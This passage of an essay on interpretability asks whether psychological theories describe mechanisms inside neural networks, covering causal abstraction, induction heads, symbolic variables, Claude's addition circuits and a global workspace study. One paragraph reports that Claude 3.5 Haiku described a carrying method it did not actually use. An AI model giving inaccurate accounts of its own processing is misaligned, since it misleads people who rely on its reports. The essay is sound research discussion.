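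The bias affects older evidence too. Plaut and McClelland compared hidden patterns to argue that their network treated regular words and exceptions almost alike in the hidden layer, but a small difference between patterns could still be important for the output. Swaps are less vulnerable to this problem, since swapping the second unit in the example always changes the answer about the complex feature. However, the investigator must first suspect that the feature is there.

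### Several explanations of one network

Coltheart worried that training could end at many different points in weight space, which would mean many networks for one task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that even a single network with known weights can fit many explanations. They trained networks on logical tasks such as "exclusive or" and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. In one strategy, they looked for a circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour by itself, then worked out what its units computed. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of one circuit. In the other, they started from an algorithm and looked for activations that affected the output as the algorithm implied when swapped between inputs. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm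 matched it in different places.

Some of this variety is harmless. For example, Network A, which solved "exclusive or", has an "either" unit and a "both" unit. Together they also count the inputs that are on, because the number of these units that are on always equals the number of inputs that are on. The network turns its output on when the count is one. This description is as true of Network A as "detect either, detect both, and subtract", which only adds detail.

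Other explanations conflict. Network D forms $y+z$ and adds $x$, while its third unit holds $x+y$ and does nothing. Call the activations of its three units $u$, $v$ and $w$. An investigator could describe the same layer with three new quantities:

- $w$, which equals $x+y$
- $u+v-w$, which equals $z$
- $u-v$, which has no effect on the output.

The new quantities preserve all the information in the old activations, which anyone can calculate from them. The output is $u+v$, which is also the sum of the first two new quantities, so on this description the network adds $x+y$ to $z$. For the input (1, 2, 3), the new quantities are 3, 3 and −4. If the investigator replaces the first with 9, its value for (4, 5, 6), and holds the other two fixed, the units' activations become 4, 8 and 9. The network outputs 12, as predicted, and the score over all pairs of inputs is 100%. But the hypothesis that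 the network uses $y+z$ also scores 100% when the investigator swaps the second unit in the ordinary way.

The two explanations differ on which partial sum the network uses, and both pass because they also differ on what counts as changing one thing. Replacing $x+y$ while holding the new quantities fixed requires raising the first two units by 3 each, and it is those units that change the answer. Geiger and colleagues give a similar example, a circuit that checks whether two pairs of inputs match and then compares the results. A reversible translation turns this circuit into one that computes the final answer one step earlier and then copies it to the output.

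Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need a unique explanation if they only want to predict and control the network. This is reasonable when the explanations agree on every planned use of the network. But it doesn't help a psychologist who wants to know whether a network reads by one route or two. If both accounts passed the tests, they would need some further reason to prefer one.

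### Which translations to allow

Network D could pass a false test after a simple change of description. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If investigators may use any reversible translation, every network matches every algorithm for its task under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different hidden states and that the hidden layer can still lead to any output.

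The rough reason is that, if every input leaves a different hidden state, a complicated enough translation can identify the input from that state and look up whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, the translation can select a hidden state that makes the network give the required answer. The translation then carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only supplies a different label for each input.

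Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In their task, a language model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With a flexible translation, language models whose weights were still random matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of swaps. Small trained models that couldn't do the task also matched it. These results weaken the evidence from any study that allows such translations, because a network cannot be using an algorithm to solve a task it doesn't solve.

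Philosophers had met this problem before. As Geiger and colleagues recount, some originally held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states in the right order. Critics replied that, with a contrived enough mapping, almost any object would count as carrying out almost any computation. Causal abstraction was meant to be stricter because it also requires the effects of interventions to match. Sutter and colleagues' proof means that this requirement isn't enough by itself.

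#### Restricting the translation

Allowing only simple translations reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem does not arise if the translation must be linear, meaning that each new quantity is a weighted sum of activations. But linear translations can still be too permissive, since the misleading description of Network D used only sums and differences. Distributed alignment search is stricter and allows only rotations, and no rotation gives Network D a perfect score for $x+y$. Even so, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found that a swap along a rotated direction can draw on information the network doesn't use and still change the output, by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

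Restricting the translation to a simple form, such as a linear one, assumes that networks store information simply, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are not stored linearly. If a hypothesis fails under a linear translation, the network may lack the proposed variable, or it may store the variable in a form that the translation can't capture. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple translation that matches less often and a complicated one that matches more often.

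Where no single cut-off is right, an investigator can run the same search on an untrained network and count only how much better the trained network does. Sutter and colleagues' results support this approach, because the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. Investigators can also test their methods on systems whose workings they already know, as Jonas and Kording did with the microprocessor. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* offers a way to build such systems by including swaps in the training, so that the network learns to follow a chosen algorithm internally as well as in its answers.

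#### Testing on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to explore which translations to allow is in connection with generalisation and prediction. For example, an investigator might choose a translation for an adding network using numbers up to 10, fix it, and then test swaps with numbers up to 100. A translation that works like a lookup table has no entry for 57, so it should fail, whereas one that matches a partial sum the network really computes has a good chance of succeeding if the network itself can add larger numbers. The new inputs must differ in kind from the old ones, because a flexible translation may also work on inputs that closely resemble those used to choose it.

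A simple lesion is more useful than new inputs for testing the description of Network D. The network's sums and differences work for numbers of any size, so new inputs would not show that the description is misleading. Deleting the third unit leaves every answer correct, so the network doesn't need a stored $x+y$ to add three numbers. Deleting the second unit, which holds $y+z$, makes the network output $x$.

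## Where psychological models have been found inside networks, and where not

The psychologist Michael Dawson was looking for rules inside small trained networks long before causal abstraction offered an exact test. He was reacting against what he calls "gee whiz connectionism" in Open Education Alberta's *Can Large Language Models Inform Cognitive Science?* Dawson objects that connectionists trained a network on a task that seemed to need rules and announced a model without rules, but never checked what the network had learned. In 1986, for example, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to put English verbs into the past tense, and suggested that it behaved lawfully without containing any explicit rule.

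### Rules inside small networks

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) examined a network that had learned to identify the type of a simple logical argument, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", and to classify it as valid or invalid. They plotted each hidden unit's activation for every argument and found that the activations fell into separate bands. They looked for what the arguments in each band had in common.

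The bands are easier to understand with the network's activation formula. Its units were most active at one particular net input $\mu$ and less active on either side:

$$a = e^{-\pi(net-\mu)^2}$$

Suppose a hidden unit has $\mu = 0$, and an argument's main connective adds 0 to its net input for "if", 0.5 for "or" and 1 for "not both", while everything else adds almost nothing. The unit's activation will then be close to 1 for "if", 0.46 for "or" and 0.04 for "not both". A plot of its activations for all the arguments would have three bands, one for each connective.

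The real network had become sensitive to the main connective. This is weak evidence for rules, because any network that solves these problems must take the connective into account, as Berkeley points out in *Connectionism Reconsidered*. Better evidence is that many of the network's "rules" closely resembled the natural deduction rules taught in logic courses. Berkeley wonders whether these rules might be the only way to determine validity, but a truth table, which checks every combination of true and false sentences, also works. The network could therefore have used another method, so the resemblance is informative.

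Berkeley and colleagues interpreted the bands after seeing them, which weakens the analysis. A stricter test would have been to move a unit's activation from one band to another and predict the network's new answer. Still, the result counts against Green's doubts about describing such hidden layers in logical terms.

Dawson also trained networks to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Inside, he found a production system, a set of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action", which psychologists have long used to model thinking. For a 2000 paper, *Using Extra Output Learning to Insert a Symbolic Theory into a Connectionist Network*, he and his colleagues made a decision tree that classified 8,124 mushrooms, then trained a network to give both the classification and the tree's reason for it. The network's internal structure matched the tree perfectly. A second network,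 which learned only the classifications, solved the problem by a different method. Training can therefore give a network a symbolic procedure that it may not learn from the task alone.

Western music theory has twelve pitch-classes (C, C♯, D and so on), but Dawson's music networks used a less familiar set of six, because they treated notes six semitones apart, such as C and F♯, as identical. A network could still tell major chords from minor ones with this code, although it would confuse C major with F♯ major. If we number the twelve pitch-classes from 0 to 11 and subtract 6 from any number above 5, C major (0, 4, 7) becomes 0, 4, 1, and C minor (0, 3, 7) becomes 0, 3, 1. Around the circle of six classes, the gaps between the notes are 1, 3 and 2 for the major chord and 1, 2 and 3 for the minor chord, and no change of key turns one pattern into the other.

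Dawson calls this an alien but formal music theory. It is easy to test as a psychological description of the network because, if it is correct, replacing C with F♯ in the input should not change the network's answer.

### Continuing a pattern and recalling a list

Language models are much larger than Dawson's networks, but researchers understand some of their parts fairly well. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Marta Quill" appears in a text and "Marta" appears again later, an induction head makes "Quill" more likely to come next. In the standard account, this takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer stores, at the position of "Quill", the information that "Marta" came just before it. At the second "Marta", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Quill" and copy it.

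Psychologists study something similar when people read a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall a word that was near it in the list, and more often one that came after it than one that came before. The context maintenance and retrieval model explains this by supposing that each word becomes associated with a mental context that changes gradually:

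$$c_t = \rho\,c_{t-1} + \beta\,x_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the context when the person reads word $t$, $x_t$ is what that word itself brings to mind, and $\rho$ and $\beta$ determine how fast the context drifts. Recalling a word brings back a mixture of its old context and $x_t$, and this mixture cues the next word recalled. The old context resembles the contexts of the words on both sides. But $x_t$ entered the context only when the person read word $t$, so it resembles only the contexts of later words.

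Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.6, the words are unrelated to one another, and the cue is an equal mixture. The table gives the match between the cue and the contexts of nearby words.

| Position relative to the recalled word | Two before | One before | One after | Two after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the cue | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

In *Linking In-Context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues compared this model of human memory with attention heads in language models. They gave the language models a sequence of tokens that appeared twice, and measured how much each head attended from a token's second appearance to the positions around its first. A perfect induction head would attend only to the position just after the first appearance. Many real heads attended mostly to that position but also to its neighbours, and more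 to later ones than to earlier ones, much like people recalling a list. Heads that the memory model fitted well were often in the middle and late layers, and disabling such heads impaired the language models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

The resemblance is interesting because psychologists developed the memory model from human data, long before anyone knew about induction heads. But the model has adjustable settings and can fit many curves that peak just after the repeated token. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so some might well fit by chance. Disabling the heads does not specifically test the resemblance either, because a head that finds the next token should matter whether or not it works like human memory. A better test would compare heads that attend equally to the next token but differ in how well the memory model describes the rest of their attention.

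People recall a list after it is gone, whereas a transformer still has it in the prompt, as Centaur did with its 256 digits. So although the memory model describes how some heads spread their attention, it doesn't follow that the network forgets or searches its memory as people do.

### Variables and roles in language models

An induction head that only matches tokens cannot follow an abstract rule. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants who had heard patterns such as "ga ti ga" could distinguish new syllables in the same pattern from new syllables in the pattern "ga ti ti". They argued that the infants had learned a rule with variables, ABA, because the test syllables were new. Many psychologists thought neural networks lacked such variables.

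Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables inside large language models in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A prompt might contain "dax fep dax" and "wug lum wug", followed by "zop nim", to which the correct continuation is "zop". They found three groups of attention heads, which they describe as follows:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads convert each token into a variable, A or B, according to its relation to the other tokens.
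2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables. After A and B, they predict A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that A stands for in the current line, here "zop".

The middle step does what an ordinary induction head does, but with variables instead of words. Yang and colleagues tested the account by moving activations between prompts in which the variables or the rule differed, and the models' answers changed as the account predicted. This is a stronger test than the one for the memory model, because the hypothesis predicts which answer should appear. But the tasks were simple patterns and analogies, so the result doesn't show that language models use variables whenever they reason.

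Besides variables, a symbolic theory needs a way to represent sentence structure. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a network that only added up the activity for each word would represent them identically. This is the binding problem, which is also the suspected cause of the models' failures at visual search.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested one solution to this problem, the tensor product representation. Smolensky, a co-author, had introduced it in 1990 as a way of designing networks. Each word has a list of numbers $f$, and so does each role $r$, such as subject or object. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives a table for that word in that role, and adding these tables gives a representation of the whole structure. Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs"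 is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

so a network could tell them apart. McCoy and colleagues' hypothesis was that ordinary networks learn codes of this kind without anyone building them in. In a trained network the numbers would look jumbled, so they allowed for a linear transformation $W$ and a constant $b$:

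$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $\otimes$ stands for the multiplication just described. They fitted this equation to a network's internal encodings, replaced the real encodings with the ones it produced, and checked whether the network still gave the same output. One of their test networks reversed lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. They also tested seven large language models, and studied one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. In all these networks, the replacement changed behaviour little or not at all.

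McCoy and colleagues added two stricter tests. They edited the encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if it had read that the doctor helped the clever lawyer. They also fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still worked when "scientist" was the subject. A list that stored each word-role pair separately would have had no entry for "scientist" as subject. The equation also uses a linear translation, so it avoids the most permissive form of the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised.

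This is good evidence for symbol-like representations but less informative about symbolic processing. The method replaces an encoding, and the original network still turns the new encoding into an answer. Rule-like encodings also would not prevent other factors from influencing behaviour. In the cipher experiments, also led by McCoy, GPT-4's accuracy depended on how probable the answer was.

#### The dispute over systematicity

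*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) defends an objection to networks that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised in 1988. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". This is easy to explain with a symbolic theory, on which both thoughts are built from the same parts. A network might also have both abilities, but nothing about networks in general guarantees that a network with one will have the other.

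Lake and Baroni claimed in 2023 to have answered this challenge. They trained a transformer on many small artificial languages in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them. For example, if "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. For each language, the network was given some examples and then had to interpret a new combination of words.

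Goodale and Mascarenhas found that this network had trouble with rules only slightly different from those in its training. Such a failure doesn't necessarily show that the network lacks symbols. For example, the training languages never produced more than eight discs, so a network might fail to repeat a disc nine times because its training had never required such a long answer. But Goodale and Mascarenhas also found unsystematic behaviour on many problems of the kind the network had been trained on, which is harder to reconcile with the network having symbols.

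They add that even perfect behaviour would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Suppose a language has only four sentences, $aRa$, $aRb$, $bRa$ and $bRb$. A system could store all four in a list and understand every one, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker understands all four rather than just three.

These results are compatible with McCoy and colleagues'. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the behaviour of one specially trained transformer, while McCoy and colleagues examined the encodings of other networks, and the two studies address different questions. If a network builds its representations from words and roles, that helps explain why it can handle both "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John", but not why training produced such a network, which is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know. The same kind of code appeared in several architectures, so a connectionist principle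 may explain this, but nobody has yet derived one as Saxe and colleagues derived the order of learning.

Fodor and Pylyshyn might reply that these networks merely implement a symbolic system. If so, a symbolic description would be true of the networks. A psychologist who wants to explain them would count that as a success, even though it would be a problem for a connectionist who hoped to replace symbols.

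### Adding two numbers

Even familiar arithmetic is a hard case for psychological models, because the user sees only the answer and not the method that produced it. Berkeley points out that pocket calculators multiply with a method based on halving and doubling, not the one children learn at school. Multiplying 13 by 12 this way means halving 13 repeatedly and ignoring remainders, which gives 13, 6, 3 and 1, and doubling 12 as many times, which gives 12, 24, 48 and 96. The doubled numbers that stand beside odd ones are then added, so 12 + 48 + 96 = 156.

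Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other acts like a memorised table for final digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This differs from the schoolbook method one might expect, in which one adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1 and then adds the tens.

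No step in this procedure carries a digit. Carrying is unnecessary as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the right answer, because only one number that close to the estimate has the right final digit. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the features for final digits were active in texts with no explicit sum, such as citations in which the year can be calculated from the volume number. Changing the features altered the answers broadly as their diagram of the two paths implied.

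The two methods should also produce different errors. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, which is ten too low, and this can happen only when the final digits add up to 10 or more. A model with two paths could be ten too low or ten too high, even when there is nothing to carry. For 32 + 43, an estimate of 69 would lead it to 65 instead of 75. A psychologist who suspected two paths could look for evidence of them in the model's errors, if it still made any, but few people would have suspected them without looking inside the model.

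When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. It had learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and to explain addition by predicting what people write about it. Nothing in the training made the explanation match the process, so the answer was probably not a lie in any ordinary sense. Psychologists have found that people's fluent accounts of their own thinking can also be mistaken. In the model's case, investigators could compare the account with the mechanism directly.

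The estimate and the table together are a psychological model, though not the obvious one. It has a rough human parallel. *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues, 1999) argued that people use different processes for approximate and exact arithmetic. Running both on every sum and combining them, as the network does, is less familiar. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats this parallel use of very different mechanisms as a general difference between language models and human thought. A language model keeps its simple shortcuts when it learns something more sophisticated, so it may be a mistake to look for a single method.

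Some networks use methods that are much further from anything people do. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round after 113 as hours do after 12. It represented each number by angles on a circle and combined them with identities such as

$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb) = \cos\big(w(a+b)\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. The network had seemed to do little more than memorise its training examples for a long time before it generalised well to new sums, a change that researchers call grokking. No psychologist would have proposed trigonometry as a way to add whole numbers, yet anyone who knows the identity can follow the explanation.

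### A global workspace

Psychologists have also applied global workspace theory, a general theory of thinking, to networks. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and outside awareness. A few pieces of information at a time enter a shared workspace, which makes them available to all the processes. People can then report them, hold them in mind and reason with them. Skilled routines, such as keeping one's balance, can run without the workspace.

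Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They began with only one property of the workspace, that people can report its contents. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at one position affects the final layer at that position and every later one, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

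$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ that of the effect. They used $J_\ell$ to obtain a direction in activation space for each word in the model's vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model somewhat more likely to say "spider", now or later, in an average context. They use the term "J-space" for the states that a few of these directions can form together. The J-space accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

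The method selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so changing them should change its reports. The important prediction was that the same directions would also serve the workspace's other functions. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, its J-space contained "spider", although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step.

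If a swap worked just as well in the rest of the model's activity, the J-space would not be special. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues found the pattern of activity for a concept by other means and divided it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The table shows how often swapping each part worked. In the first task, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. A swap counted as working if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second task, which had a hidden step, the new answer had to be the most likely one.

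| What they swapped | Naming an item | Question with a hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| The J-space directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space was much smaller than the part outside it, with a median of 6–7% of the variance for the concepts in the naming task, yet it produced most of the effect. This is among the strongest evidence in the paper, because the larger part could have had just as much effect.

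The theory also predicts that routine processing will not depend on the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model can also break lines of text at the right width without a character count in its J-space. Numbers did appear there when it was asked for the count, and changing them changed its answer.

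Removing the most active J-space directions had a similarly selective effect. The model could still classify sentences and find answers in a passage, but its accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its performance on mathematical problems dropped less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

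#### Objections from the theory's defenders and others

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) generally welcome the findings but disagree about how much they establish. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neural version of the theory, so they have a stake in its success but also know what it predicts.

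One of their objections concerned ignition, the sudden, all-or-none way a stimulus enters awareness in people. An early draft had not shown this in the model, so they suggested presenting stimuli of graded strength. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the input codes of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activity followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, where other measurements had already located the start of the workspace, it settled near one country or the other. Because the psychologists had stated the prediction before seeing the result, this is better evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards. It is not decisive, since any network that has to resolve two competing interpretations might switch abruptly at some point.

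In a more distinctive test, inspired by an older psychological experiment, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to either name the country or deliberately name another. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the workspace, the model could still name France when asked to, but when asked for another country, it mistakenly said France about five times as often as before. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how people need conscious control to suppress an automatic response.

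Other parts of the theory fit less well. People can hold only three or four items in working memory, whereas about 25 J-space directions were active at once. But many of these overlapped in meaning, and a later analysis found only about six coherent ideas. The brain's workspace also keeps its contents active through loops, while a transformer's activity passes through its layers once per token. The model can imitate a loop only by using successive layers or by reading its own output.

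In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims that "global workspace" could mean. The first is that the model has a set of representations it can report and use flexibly. The second is that these representations also form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The third is that this stream has the full structure the theory describes, including separate modules that receive its contents. They find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. On the third, Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of modules. So the theory correctly predicted what the representations do, but its account of the underlying mechanisms remains largely unconfirmed.

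The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda repeated some of the experiments on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He found weak positive effects on verbal reports and moderate success when the model had to hold a concept in mind. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. On the factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step, which suggests that the model may not have taken that step separately. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to mistakes in the replication, easy questions or a weaker model. He accepts that language models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no firm position on whether it is a global workspace.

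The workspace might also explain why a model gave a mistaken account of how it adds. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space, like human introspection, gives access to only some of a system's processing. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49, in the order a person would work them out. Adding two numbers may be more like a routine that never enters the workspace, so a model asked how it did the sum has to reconstruct the method. If so, the psychological model is right about a chain of calculations even though it is wrong about a single addition. But the two findings come from different models, and nobody has yet tested this explanation by looking for the estimate and the final digit in a model's J-space while it adds.

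### Whether published cases favour successes

In these cases, psychological models have been more reliable about what a network represents, such as a variable, a word in a role or an intermediate result, than about the steps that use those representations. This may be partly because the methods are better at finding representations than at finding those steps. Nanda distinguishes finding a network's variables from finding its algorithms, and says that the technique behind the J-space is very much about variables.

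The published cases are also a selected sample of what networks do. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their examples, including addition, come from that quarter. A psychologist who read only the examples would overestimate how often researchers can find any clear procedure.

This selection favours clear results, whether or not they support a psychological model. The addition result became well known because the obvious model was wrong, and Dawson's six pitch-classes are interesting because they contradict music theory. A partial or muddled result is less likely to become a main example. Pîslar and colleagues, for instance, looked for partial sums in GPT-2 and found a gradual transition that no simple procedure described. Such results may be more typical than the published successes suggest.

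Failures are hard to publish partly because they are hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues report many failures. In one experiment they replaced a country, month, animal or number with another and asked for facts about it. The predicted answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Swapping numbers worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, which would limit the psychological theory, or the method may miss the way the model represents them. If researchers can blame every failure on the method and still count every success for the theory, the evidence will always seem to favour the theory. Guest and Martin made the same complaint about comparisons of behaviour.

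One remedy is to choose the tasks and state the psychological prediction before looking inside the network, and then report every result. Another is to search without a preferred hypothesis. Ananthaswamy describes work at Princeton by Andrew Nam and colleagues, who want to estimate which combinations of attention heads a model needs for a task. Even a small Llama model has 1,024 heads, and so about $10^{308}$ combinations, far too many to test one by one. They are therefore training a second network to propose the combinations most likely to matter. In related work, they have labelled individual heads as helpful, harmful or irrelevant to a given task. Such a map would show how much of the network a proposed psychological model leaves out, though not what the heads do.

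## Whether behavioural or mechanistic study should lead

Nam and colleagues can search a model's attention heads without a hypothesis about how the model works, but they still have to choose a task, because a head can only help or harm the model at something. In that respect they study behaviour first. People who argue about whether behavioural or mechanistic study should lead sometimes mean only this, but they could be asking any of three questions:

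- Which study should researchers do first?
- Which evidence should they believe when the two conflict?
- Which study is more useful for predicting and controlling a network?

Behavioural study can lead in some respects and mechanistic study in others. A doctor usually asks about symptoms before ordering a scan, may trust the scan over the patient's account when the two conflict, and may then prescribe an effective drug without anyone knowing why it works.

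### Starting from behaviour

The case for studying behaviour first is strong, and supporters of mechanistic study largely accept it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe a mechanism as something that produces a phenomenon and say researchers uncover it by studying that phenomenon.

Researchers who don't first test a network's behaviour on varied cases may try to explain an ability it doesn't have. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Someone who tested the model only on lists of 30 would have tried to explain how it counts almost perfectly.

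Starting with a model's internals is also difficult in practice. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that a model with billions of weights has millions of units, and that researchers have no generally accepted way to decide which ones matter. Researchers who start from a known behaviour can narrow the search to units that affect it.

Behavioural study doesn't always have to come first. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for final digits were active in citations, where few people would have thought to test addition. Looking inside a network can therefore suggest a behavioural experiment, and researchers can use the result to decide where to look next.

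### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should start from a model's high-level properties rather than its units and circuits. They were responding partly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They describe a large network as a complex system, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce patterns that no part has by itself. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain what someone did by measuring each neuron's contribution.

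Their other main argument is about the length of explanations. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They argue that if an explanation that short captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but researchers usually explain one ability at a time. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers takes a few sentences. That doesn't imply the model could be much smaller, because it does many other things. Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that short explanations leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They are right, but this is no reason to prefer behavioural explanations, because a short one such as "this model is honest" leaves out the same cases.

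Hendrycks and Hiscott support these arguments with the field's record, which they consider very poor. In one case, researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that strongly activated a single unit in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset. In another, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed to carry out one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance. Both cases are good reasons to distrust an interpretation that nobody has tested on new inputs.

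Some of their other examples don't count against mechanistic study in particular. One is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. A 2020 study found that the maps from one method barely changed when layers of the network were filled with random numbers. But Davies and Khakzar class saliency mapping as behaviourist, because it relates an output to parts of the input.

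Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many units that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. This requires access to the network's activations, so they do not recommend studying behaviour alone. They disagree with other interpretability researchers mostly about how large a part of the network to study.

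### What the cognitive revolution changed

Davies and Khakzar favour more study of networks' internal workings, citing the history of psychology. In the 1950s many psychologists were behaviourists, who tried to explain everything people do by stimuli and responses. They could not account for how people learn language, solve problems or hold things in working memory, and in the 1960s most psychologists turned to theories of mental representations and processes. Davies and Khakzar think most deep learning research still makes the behaviourist assumption, and that interpretability could start a similar revolution. They divide interpretability into semantic interpretation, which identifies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies what it does with those representations.

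The history of psychology is weaker support for starting with mechanisms than it first appears, because the psychologists who rejected behaviourism did not begin by examining brains. Keller and Eisenmann recount that early cognitive scientists considered behaviourism insufficient but thought neuroscience premature until somebody knew which algorithms the neurons carried out. They kept using behavioural evidence, such as errors and response times, but used it to test theories about internal processes.

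Mechanistic study may be less premature for neural networks than for brains, because researchers can record and change every activation in a network. But the weights and activations alone don't reveal the algorithm, so researchers still need some idea of what it is.

Davies and Khakzar call behavioural and mechanistic study complementary. They don't claim that researchers should stop explaining individual outputs. A doctor, for example, may need to know why a network gave a particular diagnosis.

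### Models that must fit both kinds of evidence

Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, argue that neither approach is enough alone. They are concerned with trust. A bank should be able to predict whether its credit-scoring system will treat women and men equally, and a carmaker should know how to intervene if its vision system misses cyclists.

They call methods that start from behaviour "top-down". One example is LIME, which approximates a network near a single input by a simple linear formula. Suppose a network's output is the product of its two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. Near the input (2, 3), the linear approximation is

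$$g(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+2x_2-6$$

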